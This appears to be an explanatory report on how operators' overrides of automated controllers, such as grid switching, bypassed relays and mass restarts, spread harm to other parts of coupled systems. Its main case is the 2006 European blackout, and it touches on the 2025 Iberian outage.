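# When operator overrides of automated controllers cause cascading harm elsewhere

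## What counts as an override, and when does it harm someone else?

On the evening of 4 November 2006, dispatchers at the German grid company E.ON Netz joined two busbars, the heavy conductors that connect a substation's lines. They expected this to reduce the current on a heavily loaded power line by about 80 amperes. Instead, the current rose by 67 amperes, and a protection relay disconnected the line two seconds later. Within another fifteen seconds, the European grid had split into three areas, according to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, continental Europe's association of grid operators. The split cut off power to more than 15 million households.

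Most automatic systems that matter to the public have a human supervisor who can switch them off, work around them or overrule them. Engineers generally want supervisors to have this power because automatic systems fail too. But when a system is connected to others, a dispatcher, signaller or software engineer can act on the part they are working on, often for good reasons, and cause damage in a part that belongs to someone else or that nobody in the room can see. This has happened in power grids, railways, air traffic control, financial markets and large computer services. The problem extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts or equipment, because people will sometimes need to stop or correct them while they are acting on shared infrastructure.

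### Terms

An automated controller is a device or program that measures a system and acts on it without waiting for a person. For example, a protection relay measures the current in a power line and disconnects the line when the current passes a set value. A railway interlocking holds a signal at red while the route ahead conflicts with another train's, and a trading limit blocks orders above a certain size. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard for human factors, defines automation as a device or system doing by itself a job that a human used to do. In this report, a controller only has to act on its own, whether or not a human once did its job, because no human ever did a relay's job at a relay's speed.

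An override is a person's action that disables, bypasses, replaces or contradicts what an automated controller is doing or would do. The controller need not have acted yet. For example, someone who blocks a relay in the morning has overridden it, even if the overload comes in the afternoon. Overrides are one kind of manual intervention, which is any action by a person on a system that otherwise regulates itself.

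Neither word implies a mistake. The FAA standard lists manual override among the minimum requirements for any automated system. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation*, a review of research on how people work with automatic equipment, counts switching automation off as part of its ordinary "use" and reserves "misuse" for relying on it too heavily. Most of the other items on the FAA list require the machine to show its user its operating mode, its function, its failures, and whether the user has just selected a potentially unsafe mode. None requires it to show what else depends on it.

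In a coupled system, a change in one part alters the load, information or support that other parts receive. The parts often have different owners. *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020), a study for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, describes energy, transport, water and communications as networks that separate bodies run for their own local objectives, sometimes with little information about the state of the other networks. Such a system can fail even when every component behaves as designed, as happened in one of the study's eight cases, the 2019 disruption at Victoria and London Bridge in London, when backup systems did not engage.

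A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* describes blackouts and similar events in much the same way. This definition covers two narrower ones included in *Cascading Failure*, a comparison of official definitions by the German research organisation Fraunhofer. One, from a European project, requires the disruption to spread from one infrastructure to another. The other, from the Canadian grid operator AESO, concerns only the power system and requires that the losses cannot be confined to an area that studies had identified beforehand.

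Harm elsewhere is harm outside the part of the system the person was trying to protect at the time, regardless of who owns what was harmed. A dispatcher who saves a transformer but blacks out a hospital on the same company's network has caused harm elsewhere. Such harm can happen in a single step, without a cascade, and a cascade can stay entirely within the plant where it began.

### Five kinds of intervention

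People step in against an automated controller in roughly five ways, which differ in what keeps working afterwards.

| Kind | What the person does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the controller | Switches it off while the process runs on | The process, without its regulator |
| Bypassing its check | Gets round one condition that the controller enforces | The controller, with a gap in its protection |
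| Loosening its limit | Moves the value at which it acts | The controller, acting later or less often |
| Giving a contrary order | Directs equipment or people against the controller's output | Two conflicting sources of instruction |
| Stopping the process | Shuts down the thing under control | No process, and no supply to those who relied on it |

Disabling a controller may do some good. In the minutes after the 2006 split, some grid companies paused their load-frequency control, the program that adjusts power stations to keep frequency and cross-border flows on target. In some places the pause was automatic. UCTE judged that stopping the program for less than a minute helped the frequency to recover.

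Bypassing is harder to detect because the controller still appears to be on. Staff in chemical plants sometimes "jumper" a safety instrument, or wire around it, so the plant can run when the instrument would otherwise stop it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' guidance, *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, warns that this may cause the hazard the safeguard was meant to prevent, and directs staff to check the plant's specifications and hazard assessments for the device's purpose. If the device also protects a neighbouring operation and nobody recorded that, even staff who read the documents carefully will miss it.

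Loosening a limit can look like routine tuning. An engineer who raises the current at which a relay trips keeps the line in service for longer, but also lets a fault on it last longer. An order that contradicts an automated controller is dangerous because some people or machines may follow the order while others follow the automated controller. This can happen when an air traffic controller's instruction conflicts with an aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment.

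Stopping a process is different from disabling its controller. If operators switch off a chemical reactor's temperature control, the reaction continues. Shutting the reactor down usually makes it safer, but it also cuts off the steam that the factory next door was drawing from it. Whether stopping is the cautious choice therefore depends on who was using the process as well as on the process itself.

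### The four-part test

Stories of interventions that went wrong are easy to collect and easy to stretch. The same four questions therefore apply to every case:

1. Was automatic control in place?
2. Did a person change its course?
3. Did harm fall outside the part that the person was protecting?
4. Would that harm have been smaller without the intervention?

In a full case of harm elsewhere from an override, the answer to every question is yes. Some famous accidents don't meet that standard. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow describes a fire aboard the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* near New Orleans. Oil from a gash in the hull had seeped into the hot engine room and ignited. The crew sprayed it with water, which spread the oil and broke it into finer, more flammable particles. This made matters worse, but no automated controller was managing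 the fire, so the answer to the first question is no.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania involved an override that did harm, but the answer to the third question is no. Emergency pumps had started automatically to inject cooling water, and the operators reduced the flow. More than half of the reactor core melted. The core was part of the plant the operators were trying to save, and the damage stayed largely inside the plant.

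The busbar switching of 2006 fails on a different question from the earlier cases, the second. A relay was in operation and the harm spread across a continent, but the dispatchers never touched the relay. They changed the flow of current, and the relay responded as it was set to. The second answer is therefore no, or at best a partial yes if pushing a controller past its threshold counts as changing its course. Manual switching has also set off automatic protection in other grid failures. Where a later case passes only part of the test, that part is identified in the case's section.

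The fourth question is the hardest because it concerns events that did not happen. UCTE concluded that the busbar decision "cannot be considered as a cause of the disturbance" because the grid was already insecure, meaning that the loss of one more line could have started the cascade. This is a fair finding about root causes, but it does not settle what would have happened without the decision. In UCTE's own simulation, the manoeuvre added current to a line with almost no margin left, so the line would probably have held for longer without it. How much longer is unclear, and according to UCTE there was no time left to relieve the line by changing power stations' output.

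Hindsight makes the question even harder. Perrow observes that when failures interact in ways nobody understands at the time, people can say what the operator should have done only by looking back. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* adds that investigators who find two conditions after an accident tend to blame them, and nobody checks the plants that had both and ran without trouble. An override can be one of the conditions they blame.

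The fourth question also covers deliberate sacrifice. Grid operators sometimes black out a few districts to keep the rest supplied. This harms those districts, but if the whole grid would otherwise have collapsed, they would have lost power anyway, so the answer to the fourth question is no.

### Tight coupling

A mistaken correction does limited damage if the person can take it back in time. Perrow's idea of tight coupling explains why that is often impossible. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define a tightly coupled system as one in which each part has tight links to many others, so that a change in one can rapidly affect the rest. Perrow lists the traits in more detail:

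- Processes cannot stand by until somebody attends to them.
- Steps must follow a fixed order.
- Only one method reaches the goal.
- There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.
- Buffers and substitutes are available only if designers put them there in advance.

To undo an override, a person has to notice that things have become worse, work out that their own action is the reason, choose a way to reverse it and carry that out. Fast processes leave little time to notice, and in 2006 the dispatchers had two seconds. When steps must follow a fixed order, reversing an action may take much longer than the action itself. The European grid split in seconds but took 38 minutes to reconnect. When only one method works, people have no alternative to fall back on, and when a system has little slack, nothing absorbs the error while they think. Perrow's contrasting example is a university,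 where a dean can retract or delay a mistaken decision and usually little has happened in the meantime.

Speed matters more when people don't understand what they are looking at, and Perrow's second variable, interactive complexity, concerns that understanding. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes it as the condition in which no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do. An academic *Book Review* of Perrow's work, which measures speed against the pace of human thought, argues that tight coupling raises the odds of an operator's intervention doing harm, since the operator may well have misread the problem. Perrow writes the same of safety systems, which also act before anyone knows what is wrong, so his argument gives no general reason against overriding automated controllers.

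At Three Mile Island, operators misread the state of the plant for about two hours. The instruments gave correct but misleading indications, as *Accidents, Normal* describes. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made the situation worse, until a new arrival worked out what was wrong and saved the rest of the core. Although the plant was tightly coupled, staff had some room to improvise. They used two pumps that were not designed to cool a core, and although one soon failed, the other ran for days.

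Perrow also describes a dilemma over who should have the power to intervene. Tight coupling favours central control, because events move fast and only those at the top have a complete view of the system. Complexity favours the people at the equipment, because only they can make sense of small failures as they interact. Perrow found no clear way to have both, short of massive and inefficient redesign. The dilemma is arguably worse in the infrastructure that Carhart and colleagues describe, because separate bodies run the networks and there may be no central authority with a view of the whole.

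Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic. They argue that he treats accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems as inevitable because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, and backup equipment does add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system, or loosen the coupling. Dulac and colleagues' main example is air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers between them. Ample distance between aircraft also lets controllers correct a mistake before it endangers anyone.

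Perrow uses air traffic control similarly, as an example of a system that became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. The two sides therefore agree that the time available to fix a mistaken correction is partly a design choice, which is the most important point for overrides. They disagree about whether some dangerous systems should exist at all, but the 2006 blackout does not depend on that question, since UCTE found that proper calculations would have revealed the danger beforehand. Designing a system to allow more time has drawbacks. Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers often choose tight coupling because it delivers more function and efficiency, and they hold that engineering alone cannot settle how much risk to accept in exchange.

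## How can a fix in one place cause damage in another?

A correction reaches the rest of a coupled system through something that the parts share, such as a power flow, a data service, a stretch of airspace or a market. The damage can travel by at least five routes:

1. Load moves to a parallel path that has less room for it.
2. A support that other parts relied on disappears.
3. Two controllers receive conflicting orders.
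4. Someone lifts a limit, and the disturbance that the limit used to stop passes through.
5. Many parts restart at once and overload something they all use.

A precaution against one of these may do nothing against another. For instance, spare capacity on a neighbouring power line doesn't help two pilots who have contradictory instructions.

### Load moves to a parallel path

Suppose a power station at A sends 600 megawatts (MW) to a city at D along two routes, one through B and one through C. The power divides between the routes according to each line's reactance, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current, so operators cannot simply direct it down the emptier route. In the simplified calculation engineers use for quick studies, they multiply the flow on each line by its reactance and add up the results along a route. The total must be the same for every route between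 the same two points.

Lines A-B and C-D have a reactance of 1, and lines B-D and A-C have a reactance of 2. Both routes therefore have a total reactance of 3, and each carries 300 MW. Line B-D can carry only 310 MW, so its operator decides to relieve it by closing a spare link with a reactance of 1 between B and C.

| Line | Limit (MW) | Link open | Link closed | After C-D trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
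| A-B | 400 | 300 | 360 | 450 |
| A-C | 400 | 300 | 240 | 150 |
| B-C | 400 | 0 | 120 | 150, reversed |
| B-D | 310 | 300 | 240 | 600 |
| C-D | 350 | 300 | 360 | 0 |

Once the link closes, 120 MW flows from B to C. The totals now match at 840 on all three routes from A to D, including the new one through B and C. The flow on B-D falls to 240 MW, as the operator intended. But the flow on C-D, which belongs to a neighbouring company, rises to 360 MW. That is 10 MW above the line's limit, so its relay disconnects it. All 600 MW then has to reach the city over B-D, which can carry barely half of that. B-D trips too, and the city loses its supply.

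If the operator's screens show only the lines through B, the manoeuvre seems to have worked until C-D trips. A-B is carrying more than before but is still within its limit, and B-D is now well below its limit.

Closing the link also lowered the power the network could deliver. With the link open, each route takes half of the total, so B-D reaches its limit when the total is 620 MW. With the link closed, C-D takes 60 per cent of the total and reaches its limit when the total is 583 MW. The result depends on the neighbour's equipment as much as on the link. If C-D could carry 400 MW instead of 350, closing the link would raise the network's capacity to 667 MW.

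The overload became a blackout because the network had no reserve. It already violated the N-1 rule, which requires that the loss of any single element not set off a cascade. Even with the link open, a lightning strike on C-D would have pushed 600 MW onto B-D. To follow the rule, the operators would have had to limit the total to 310 MW, and at that level closing the link would not have overloaded any line.

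The calculation leaves out energy losses, voltage and time. Real protection equipment often allows a slight overload for a while, and the operator could use those minutes to reopen the link, provided someone at the neighbouring company called.

### When an added link helps and when it hurts

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make everyone's journey take longer, because each driver picks the route that is quickest for them. Adding a line to a power grid can also make the network perform worse, even though nobody picks a route there. Engineers call this Braess's paradox too.

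*Braess's paradox in oscillator networks, desynchronization and power outage* (Witthaut and Timme, 2012) describes how adding a line to a power grid can cause a failure without involving a relay. In its model, power stations and consumers are rotating machines that must turn in step. The power on a line depends on the angle between the machines at its two ends, and no line can carry more than a fixed maximum. The angles around every closed loop must add up to zero or a whole number of turns. A new line creates new loops, each with this condition. Sometimes no set of angles satisfies all the conditions, and the machines fall out of step.

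Witthaut and Timme then tried adding 20 arbitrary links, one at a time, to a map of the British transmission grid. Seven made it easier for the grid to stay in step, eleven made no difference and two made it harder. With one of the two harmful links, the most heavily loaded line was two links away from the new one. The test used the grid's real layout, but the researchers chose ten of the 120 nodes at random to be generators and treated the rest as consumers.

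Arches, Fleurantin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the occurrence of Braess paradox in the synchronization threshold*, derived a rule for telling harmful links from helpful ones in a similar model. When the connections are just too weak to hold the machines in step, the machines drift apart in a particular pattern. A link is harmful if its pull on the two machines it joins adds to that drift, and helpful if it opposes it. They tested the rule on small random networks, keeping only links with a predicted effect of at least 1 per cent and excluding those between machines at very different angles. The rule correctly classified more than 98 per cent of the remaining 542 links, 36 of which were harmful. It is less reliable for the excluded links, because a link that hurts while it is weak may help at full strength.

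Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids*, give a rule for flows and overloads that a person could apply by looking at a map. Strengthening a line draws more power through it. Since the power stations and consumers have not changed, the extra power has to circulate in a loop. The loop adds to the load on lines where it runs in the same direction as the existing flow and reduces the load where it runs the other way. In the four-node example, the 120 MW on the new link splits into two loops of 60 MW. One runs from B through C and D and back to B, which adds 60 MW to C-D and takes 60 MW off B-D. The other runs from B through C and A and back to B, which takes 60 MW off A-C and adds 60 MW to A-B.

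Schäfer and colleagues predict whether an upgrade will be harmful by finding the shortest loop that contains both the upgraded line and the most heavily loaded line, then checking the direction of the loop flow on the loaded line. On simulated networks, the method identified between 72 and 89 per cent of the harmful upgrades and was wrong in about 3 to 11 per cent of cases. It gave no prediction in the remaining cases, because two equally short loops pointed in opposite directions.

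In the four-node example, checking only the line closest to its limit would miss the overload. That line is B-D, and the loop flow relieves it, so closing the link would pass the check. The overload appears on C-D, which had 50 MW to spare. An operator would need to check every line with a modest margin, including other companies' lines. The rule also assumes a very small change, but closing a switch adds a whole link at once.

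Schäfer and colleagues also reproduced the paradox with real machines. They built a small grid with two generators and two electronic units that imitate generators, then made it easier for current to pass through one line. The load decreased on the line next to it and increased on a line farther away. They stopped before causing a failure, which would have destroyed the equipment.

Their simulation of Germany's grid plans shows that the paradox can affect lines owned by a different company. When they added the grid company Amprion's planned reinforcements near Gütersloh to the model, flows rose along a corridor where most of the unreinforced lines belonged to another company, Tennet, which had no plans to upgrade them. In a second case, a new long-distance link from Emden overloaded an older local line unless the local line was upgraded first. The team points out that the 2006 busbar coupling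 at the Landesbergen substation also added a connection.

When Schäfer and colleagues doubled the capacity of each line of the German grid in turn, most load changes on other lines were tiny, but the larger ones were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Harmful links are much rarer in the synchrony models, but those studies count effects on how easily the whole grid stays in step, which an addition can improve even as it loads a particular line more heavily. Coletta and Jacquod (2015), in *Linear Stability and the Braess Paradox in Coupled Oscillators Networks*, therefore separate four outcomes, since a new line can raise or lower the grid's stability and can also raise or lower the flows. The near-even split in load changes is more relevant to an operator worried about a neighbour's relay.

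The same link can be harmful on an ordinary day and valuable after a failure, so a dispatcher cannot decide once and for all whether a switch is safe to close. Blumsack, Lave and Ilić (2006), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Relationship Between Congestion and Reliability*, worked through a four-node network much like the one above, with 100 MW of demand and lines that carry 55 MW each. Adding the middle link limited the cheap power station to about 92 MW. A more expensive station had to supply the rest, which raised the cost of supply from $1,620 to $1,945 an hour. But if the two lines into the city could each carry 100 MW and one of them failed, the middle link would let the cheap station deliver the full 100 MW instead of only 55 MW.

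Automatic control can sometimes remove the problem. In *Curing Braess' Paradox by Secondary Control in Power Grids* (2018), adding a line to an eight-node model grid made it lose synchrony, but the grid stayed synchronized when controllers at every node adjusted the power produced or consumed there. An operator who disabled those controllers before connecting the line would lose that protection.

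### A support that others relied on disappears

Damage can also spread without any load moving, because many devices have a second function that the person switching them off doesn't have in mind. For example, *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) describes how a power grid supplies electricity to the communication network that controls it. An operator who disconnects a district to protect the grid may therefore cut off equipment that the grid needs. This happened in Texas in February 2021, when emergency power cuts reached gas facilities that were supplying power stations.

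*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) calculates how far such failures can spread. In its model, each station in a power network is paired with one computer in a control network, and neither works without the other. A station or computer also fails if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network. When some stations are removed at random, their computers fail, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers fail too and take down their stations, which isolates more stations. The process continues until nothing else fails.

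As a single, very large random network loses members, its connected core shrinks gradually. If each member has four connections on average, the core disappears when about 75 per cent of the members are gone. Two interdependent networks of the same kind collapse after a loss of about 39 per cent. About 31 per cent of the original members are still working together just before that point, but almost none are just after it.

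The collapse is abrupt because each network's surviving core depends on the other's. A small core in one network can support only a few scattered members of the other. Most of these are not connected to one another, so they fail, which shrinks the first core further. Below a certain size, the two cores cannot sustain each other. Well-connected hubs make a single network robust against random failures, but they offer less protection here because a hub may depend on a poorly connected member of the other network.

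The collapse may not look abrupt at first. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a review by Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), describes a long stage in cascades near the threshold when the working core shrinks very slowly, before the losses accelerate. The review presents this stage as a chance to stop the cascade with few resources, but an operator could mistake it for a recovery and choose that moment to switch something off.

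Buldyrev and colleagues' model does not simulate the flow of electricity. A power station works as long as it has its computer and its connection to the main cluster, even if its lines are overloaded, and no computer has a battery. These omissions matter a good deal. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010) compared simulated blackout sizes with measures based only on a grid's connections, and found only a mild correlation in individual simulations. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) argues that more interdependence can make cascades less likely. In its simulations, power shifted to parallel lines when a line failed, and the damage grew more gradually than in a model of simple contagion.

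That is plausible, since a communication link can spread trouble but can also carry the commands that relieve an overloaded line. Parandehgheibi and colleagues designed a control method that uses these links. It identifies which failures are unavoidable because equipment has lost its connection, then redistributes power so that the remaining communication equipment stays on and no line overloads. In many of their scenarios, the method kept supply close to the best achievable level. The abrupt collapse is therefore best read as a warning about systems where each part depends completely on one other part and nobody redistributes anything.

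### Conflicting orders, lifted limits and mass restarts

Two sets of instructions can each be safe on their own but dangerous in combination. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and an automatic system tells both drivers to keep right. A police officer who doesn't know this tells them both to keep left, which would also prevent a crash if both obeyed. But if one driver follows the system and the other follows the officer, they collide. The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, followed this pattern.

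The conflict can also build up inside a single machine. Many industrial controllers keep a running total of past errors and push harder the longer an error lasts. If a worker holds a valve half shut by hand while the controller signals it to open, that total keeps growing. When the worker lets go, the valve opens well past the right position and sends a surge to the equipment downstream.

A limit on one device can also protect the rest of the system. For example, a substation might supply ten streets, each with its own circuit breaker that disconnects it within a tenth of a second of a fault. The main breaker waits half a second to give the street breakers time to work. If one street's breaker keeps tripping for no apparent reason, an engineer might block it. At the next real fault on that street, current would keep flowing until the main breaker opened, cutting power to all ten streets instead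 of one. Bypassing a limit on orders can cause similar harm in a financial market. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London dismissed the warnings on a mistaken order, and share prices fell across Europe.

Raising a limit slightly may do no harm for years, because the harm requires a disturbance that falls between the old limit and the new one. People can therefore easily forget the change before such a disturbance occurs, and have difficulty recognising it as a cause afterwards.

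Restarting many parts at once is dangerous because systems usually rely on their users acting at different times. Suppose 10,000 computers each contact a login server once every ten minutes. The server receives about 17 requests a second and can handle 50. An engineer then restarts all 10,000 computers to clear a fault, and they all contact the server in the same second. The server needs 200 seconds to work through the queue. That delay would be tolerable if the computers waited, but any computer still waiting after 30 seconds times out and sends a new request, which adds to the queue.

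By then the server has answered 1,500 computers. The other 8,500 have stopped waiting, but their requests are still in the queue, with 8,500 new requests behind them. If the server handles requests in order of arrival, it spends the next half minute working at full capacity on answers that nobody will use, while the queue keeps growing. Other services that use the server for logins also fail, though nobody restarted them. Amazon's cloud service had an overload of this kind in October 2025 after its DynamoDB database recovered from a fault.

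The remedy in this example is to restart the computers a thousand at a time, one group every half minute. The server can then handle each group along with the ordinary traffic from the computers already running, and the restart takes about five minutes. Power companies have the same problem after a blackout, when every refrigerator and heater in a district starts at once, so they also reconnect customers in stages.

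### Small failures and deliberate sacrifices

Efforts to prevent small blackouts can make large ones more frequent. In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues found this in some cases when they simulated a transmission grid that is upgraded over time. In other cases, blackouts of every size became rarer, but large ones remained just as common relative to small ones.

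Newman and colleagues attribute this to a strong connection between small and large blackouts, which arise from the same long-term process. A plausible explanation is that small blackouts reveal weak lines and prompt the owners to strengthen them. If operators use emergency switching to prevent these blackouts, demand can keep growing on lines that nobody has strengthened, and the whole grid moves closer to its limits. The result concerns years of policy, so it gives little guidance on whether to prevent a particular small blackout. But it suggests that a record of successful interventions can be misleading evidence that a system is safe.

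How often very large blackouts occur in a model depends partly on how researchers simulate the spread of failures. In blackout records, sizes roughly follow a power law, in which larger events become steadily rarer but never negligible. Some models reproduce this pattern, while others produce only very small blackouts and enormous ones. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) tried to reconcile the two by varying how much overload the lines tolerate and the rules by which overloaded lines fail. Valdez and colleagues trace the difference to those rules. The models that produce a power law remove one overloaded line at a time and recalculate the flows, whereas the others remove all the overloaded parts at once.

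A person who steps in during a cascade also changes the order of failures, which can sometimes help. In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (2004), Motter showed that deliberately removing parts of a network right after the first failure can save much of the rest. The simulated network had 5,000 nodes, a few of them very well connected. Each node sent a packet to every other along the shortest route and could carry 50 per cent more traffic than it normally did. When Motter removed the five busiest nodes, their traffic shifted to other nodes and overloaded them, setting off a cascade that left only about 6 per cent of the network connected. When Motter also removed a suitable number of minor nodes before the overloads spread, about 60 per cent stayed connected.

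The best nodes to remove were those that created more traffic than they carried for others, because removing them reduced the total load without closing important routes. When Motter removed too few nodes, the cascade still did most of the damage, and when he removed too many, the cascade largely stopped but the removals caused nearly all the loss. Cutting the links whose traffic had grown most helped less than removing nodes, but it still kept about six times as much of the network connected as doing nothing.

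Motter's defender knows the whole network and acts before any overloaded node has failed, advantages that a real operator lacks. The model also treats all nodes as equally important, so losing a hospital matters no more than losing a car park. Unlike electricity, its packets take the shortest route.

In the four-node grid, once C-D has tripped, reopening the link between B and C cannot save the city's supply, because all the power still has to reach the city over B-D. Disconnecting 290 MW of the city's demand would bring B-D down to its limit and keep the other 310 MW supplied. This would have to happen before B-D's relay trips the line, and the people able to disconnect the city's customers may not work for either of the companies whose lines are failing.

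## How did grid operators' switching spread the blackouts of 2006 and 2025?

Grid companies try to prevent cascades by preparing for failures. Under the N-1 rule, losing any single element must not set off a cascade. As UCTE worded the rule in 2006, the loss must also not cut off a significant amount of consumption, and the equipment still in service must be able to take over the load. A company may accept some loss of supply in its own area if the loss is predictable and stays local.

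Deliberate switching uses up the margin that the rule protects. Suppose three identical parallel lines each carry 300 MW and have a limit of 500 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 450 MW each, so the network meets the rule. If an operator switches one off for maintenance, the other two also carry 450 MW each, which is within their limits, but the failure of either would now put 900 MW on the last one. Operators therefore have to repeat the calculation for every planned change and, as the four-node example showed, include their neighbours' lines.

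If operators make a switching mistake, protection relays leave them little time to correct it. Each end of a high-voltage line has its own relay and circuit breaker. On long lines, many relays open the breaker when the ratio of voltage to current falls too low. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio falls sharply. A heavy overload or a regional voltage collapse also lowers the ratio, so these relays can disconnect a line that has no fault. Their settings are based on the line itself and do not account for where the power will flow next.

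### A line switched off for a ship

On 18 September 2006, the German shipyard Meyerwerft asked E.ON Netz to switch off the Conneforde-Diele line, a pair of 380-kilovolt (kV) circuits, so that the cruise ship *Norwegian Pearl* could travel down the river Ems to the North Sea. The yard wanted the line off at 01:00 on 5 November. E.ON Netz had switched it off several times in previous years. E.ON Netz found no violation of the N-1 rule, and the neighbouring companies, RWE TSO in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, found their own grids heavily loaded but secure. As a precaution, the companies cut the capacity available for trade from Germany to the Netherlands by about 500 MW during the planned outage.

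Around noon on 3 November, the yard asked for the line to be switched off three hours earlier, at 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed after roughly estimating the flows, without an N-1 calculation. The precautionary reduction in trading could not be moved to the new time, because the trading rules allowed no reduction for 4 November after 08:00 on 3 November. E.ON Netz also left the outage out of the forecast file it sent to the other grid companies on the evening of 3 November. RWE TSO and TenneT learned of the new time at 19:00 on 4 November, less than three hours before the switching.

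RWE TSO ran an N-1 calculation at 21:30 and found its own grid secure. The calculation left out failures in E.ON Netz's grid, because no UCTE rule defined how far beyond its own grid a company had to check. E.ON Netz ran no N-1 calculation. Unlike most UCTE members, it did not run them regularly, and its control centre had no tool that ran them automatically.

At 21:38 and 21:39, the dispatchers switched off the two circuits. The flow on another line, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, rose by more than 600 MW. According to UCTE's later simulations, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule from that moment, because the loss of either of two other busy lines would have pushed the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line past its relay setting.

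### Two settings on one line

The Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line joined E.ON Netz's grid to RWE TSO's, and each company chose the settings at its own end.

| | Landesbergen (E.ON Netz) | Wehrendorf (RWE TSO) |
|---|---|---|
| Current the line can carry continuously | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Alarm | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A, for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Relay disconnects the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

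A line stops carrying power when the breaker at either end opens, so the lower of the two settings was the line's limit. A dispatcher who knew only the Landesbergen values could believe that the line would tolerate 2,500 A for an hour.

E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know the Wehrendorf settings. RWE TSO said it had supplied them through the companies' routine data exchange, most recently in September 2003. It also gave E.ON Netz the 1,795 A warning value by phone at 21:41, and mentioned the relay settings in one of three later rounds of calls, the last at 21:52. The information therefore reached the control centre no later than about twenty minutes before the accident, but UCTE found that E.ON Netz did not take it into account.

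The flow on the line then rose by about 130 MW between 22:02 and 22:10. UCTE attributed roughly 70 MW of this to a change in the exchange between Germany and the Netherlands and another 30 MW to power stations in E.ON Netz's area raising their output. Such changes are normal around the hour, when new trading schedules begin. At 22:08, with the current above the warning value, RWE TSO phoned E.ON Netz and asked for urgent action.

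Cost and time strongly influenced the choice of remedy. Under German law and E.ON Netz's own procedures, dispatchers had to try free measures, such as switching, before paying power stations to change their output. The paid measure took at least 15 minutes to arrange. E.ON Netz had seen no immediate need for it between 21:40 and 22:07, and after that it was too slow. Switching was then one of the few options that could still work in time.

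The dispatchers decided to couple the busbars at Landesbergen. The busbars were normally kept apart to limit short-circuit currents when a particular power station was running, but that station was idle. The dispatchers relied on experience and did not consult RWE TSO or run a load-flow calculation, which works out how power will divide among the lines. When they made the connection at 22:10:11, the current rose by 67 A instead of falling by the expected 80 A, and the relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line.

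A 220 kV line nearby could not carry the diverted power and tripped too. More lines then tripped in Germany, Austria, Croatia and Hungary. By 22:10:28 the voltage had fallen so far that relays disconnected all the lines south of the river Main in central Germany, and the grid split. Manual switching had set off automatic protection, and UCTE found no technical failure behind the disturbance.

### Three grids out of balance

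The western part of the grid had been importing almost 9,000 MW from the east. Without that power, its frequency fell from 50 hertz (Hz) to about 49 Hz in eight seconds, and automatic equipment disconnected about 17,000 MW of customer demand to stop the fall. This was nearly twice the missing import because about 10,900 MW of generation also disconnected. Much of that generation came from wind farms and small heat-and-power plants on local distribution grids, which only had to withstand smaller frequency changes than large power stations did.

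The north-eastern part instead had a surplus of more than 10,000 MW. Many wind farms disconnected automatically, which helped at first. A few minutes later they reconnected automatically, outside the grid companies' control, and sent more power towards Poland and the Czech Republic. Some lines there reached 120 to 140 per cent of their limits, and UCTE saw a real danger that the grid would split again. Manual and automatic measures contained the disturbance.

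Some manual actions during the recovery made matters worse, for much the same reason as the busbar coupling had. Distribution companies began reconnecting customers without knowing the state of the wider grid, which slowed the return to normal frequency. Several attempts to rejoin the three areas failed because the companies making them had information about only part of the grid.

UCTE named two main causes. E.ON Netz's grid did not meet the N-1 rule after the Conneforde-Diele line went off, and E.ON Netz did not coordinate well enough with its neighbours. The busbar coupling is on neither list, for the reason given earlier, but several of the recommendations would have caught it:

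- Companies should simulate failures outside their own area as well as inside it.
- Control centres should run N-1 calculations automatically and regularly, and link them to their alarms.
- Companies should prepare remedies in advance and check them by numerical simulation.
- Neighbours should train together and share data, security analyses and planned remedies.
- A common platform should show every company the state of the whole grid in real time.

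UCTE also asked for a plan for disturbances that cross borders, with clear duties for distribution companies during restoration. It wanted legal changes that would let grid companies order power stations to change their output and receive data at least every minute from plants on distribution grids.

### The oscillations of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The outage affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association that succeeded UCTE, appointed an expert panel led by engineers from two grid companies unaffected by the blackout. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. It called the event the first of its kind because the cascade spread through rising voltage. The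 2006 cascade had spread through overloaded lines.

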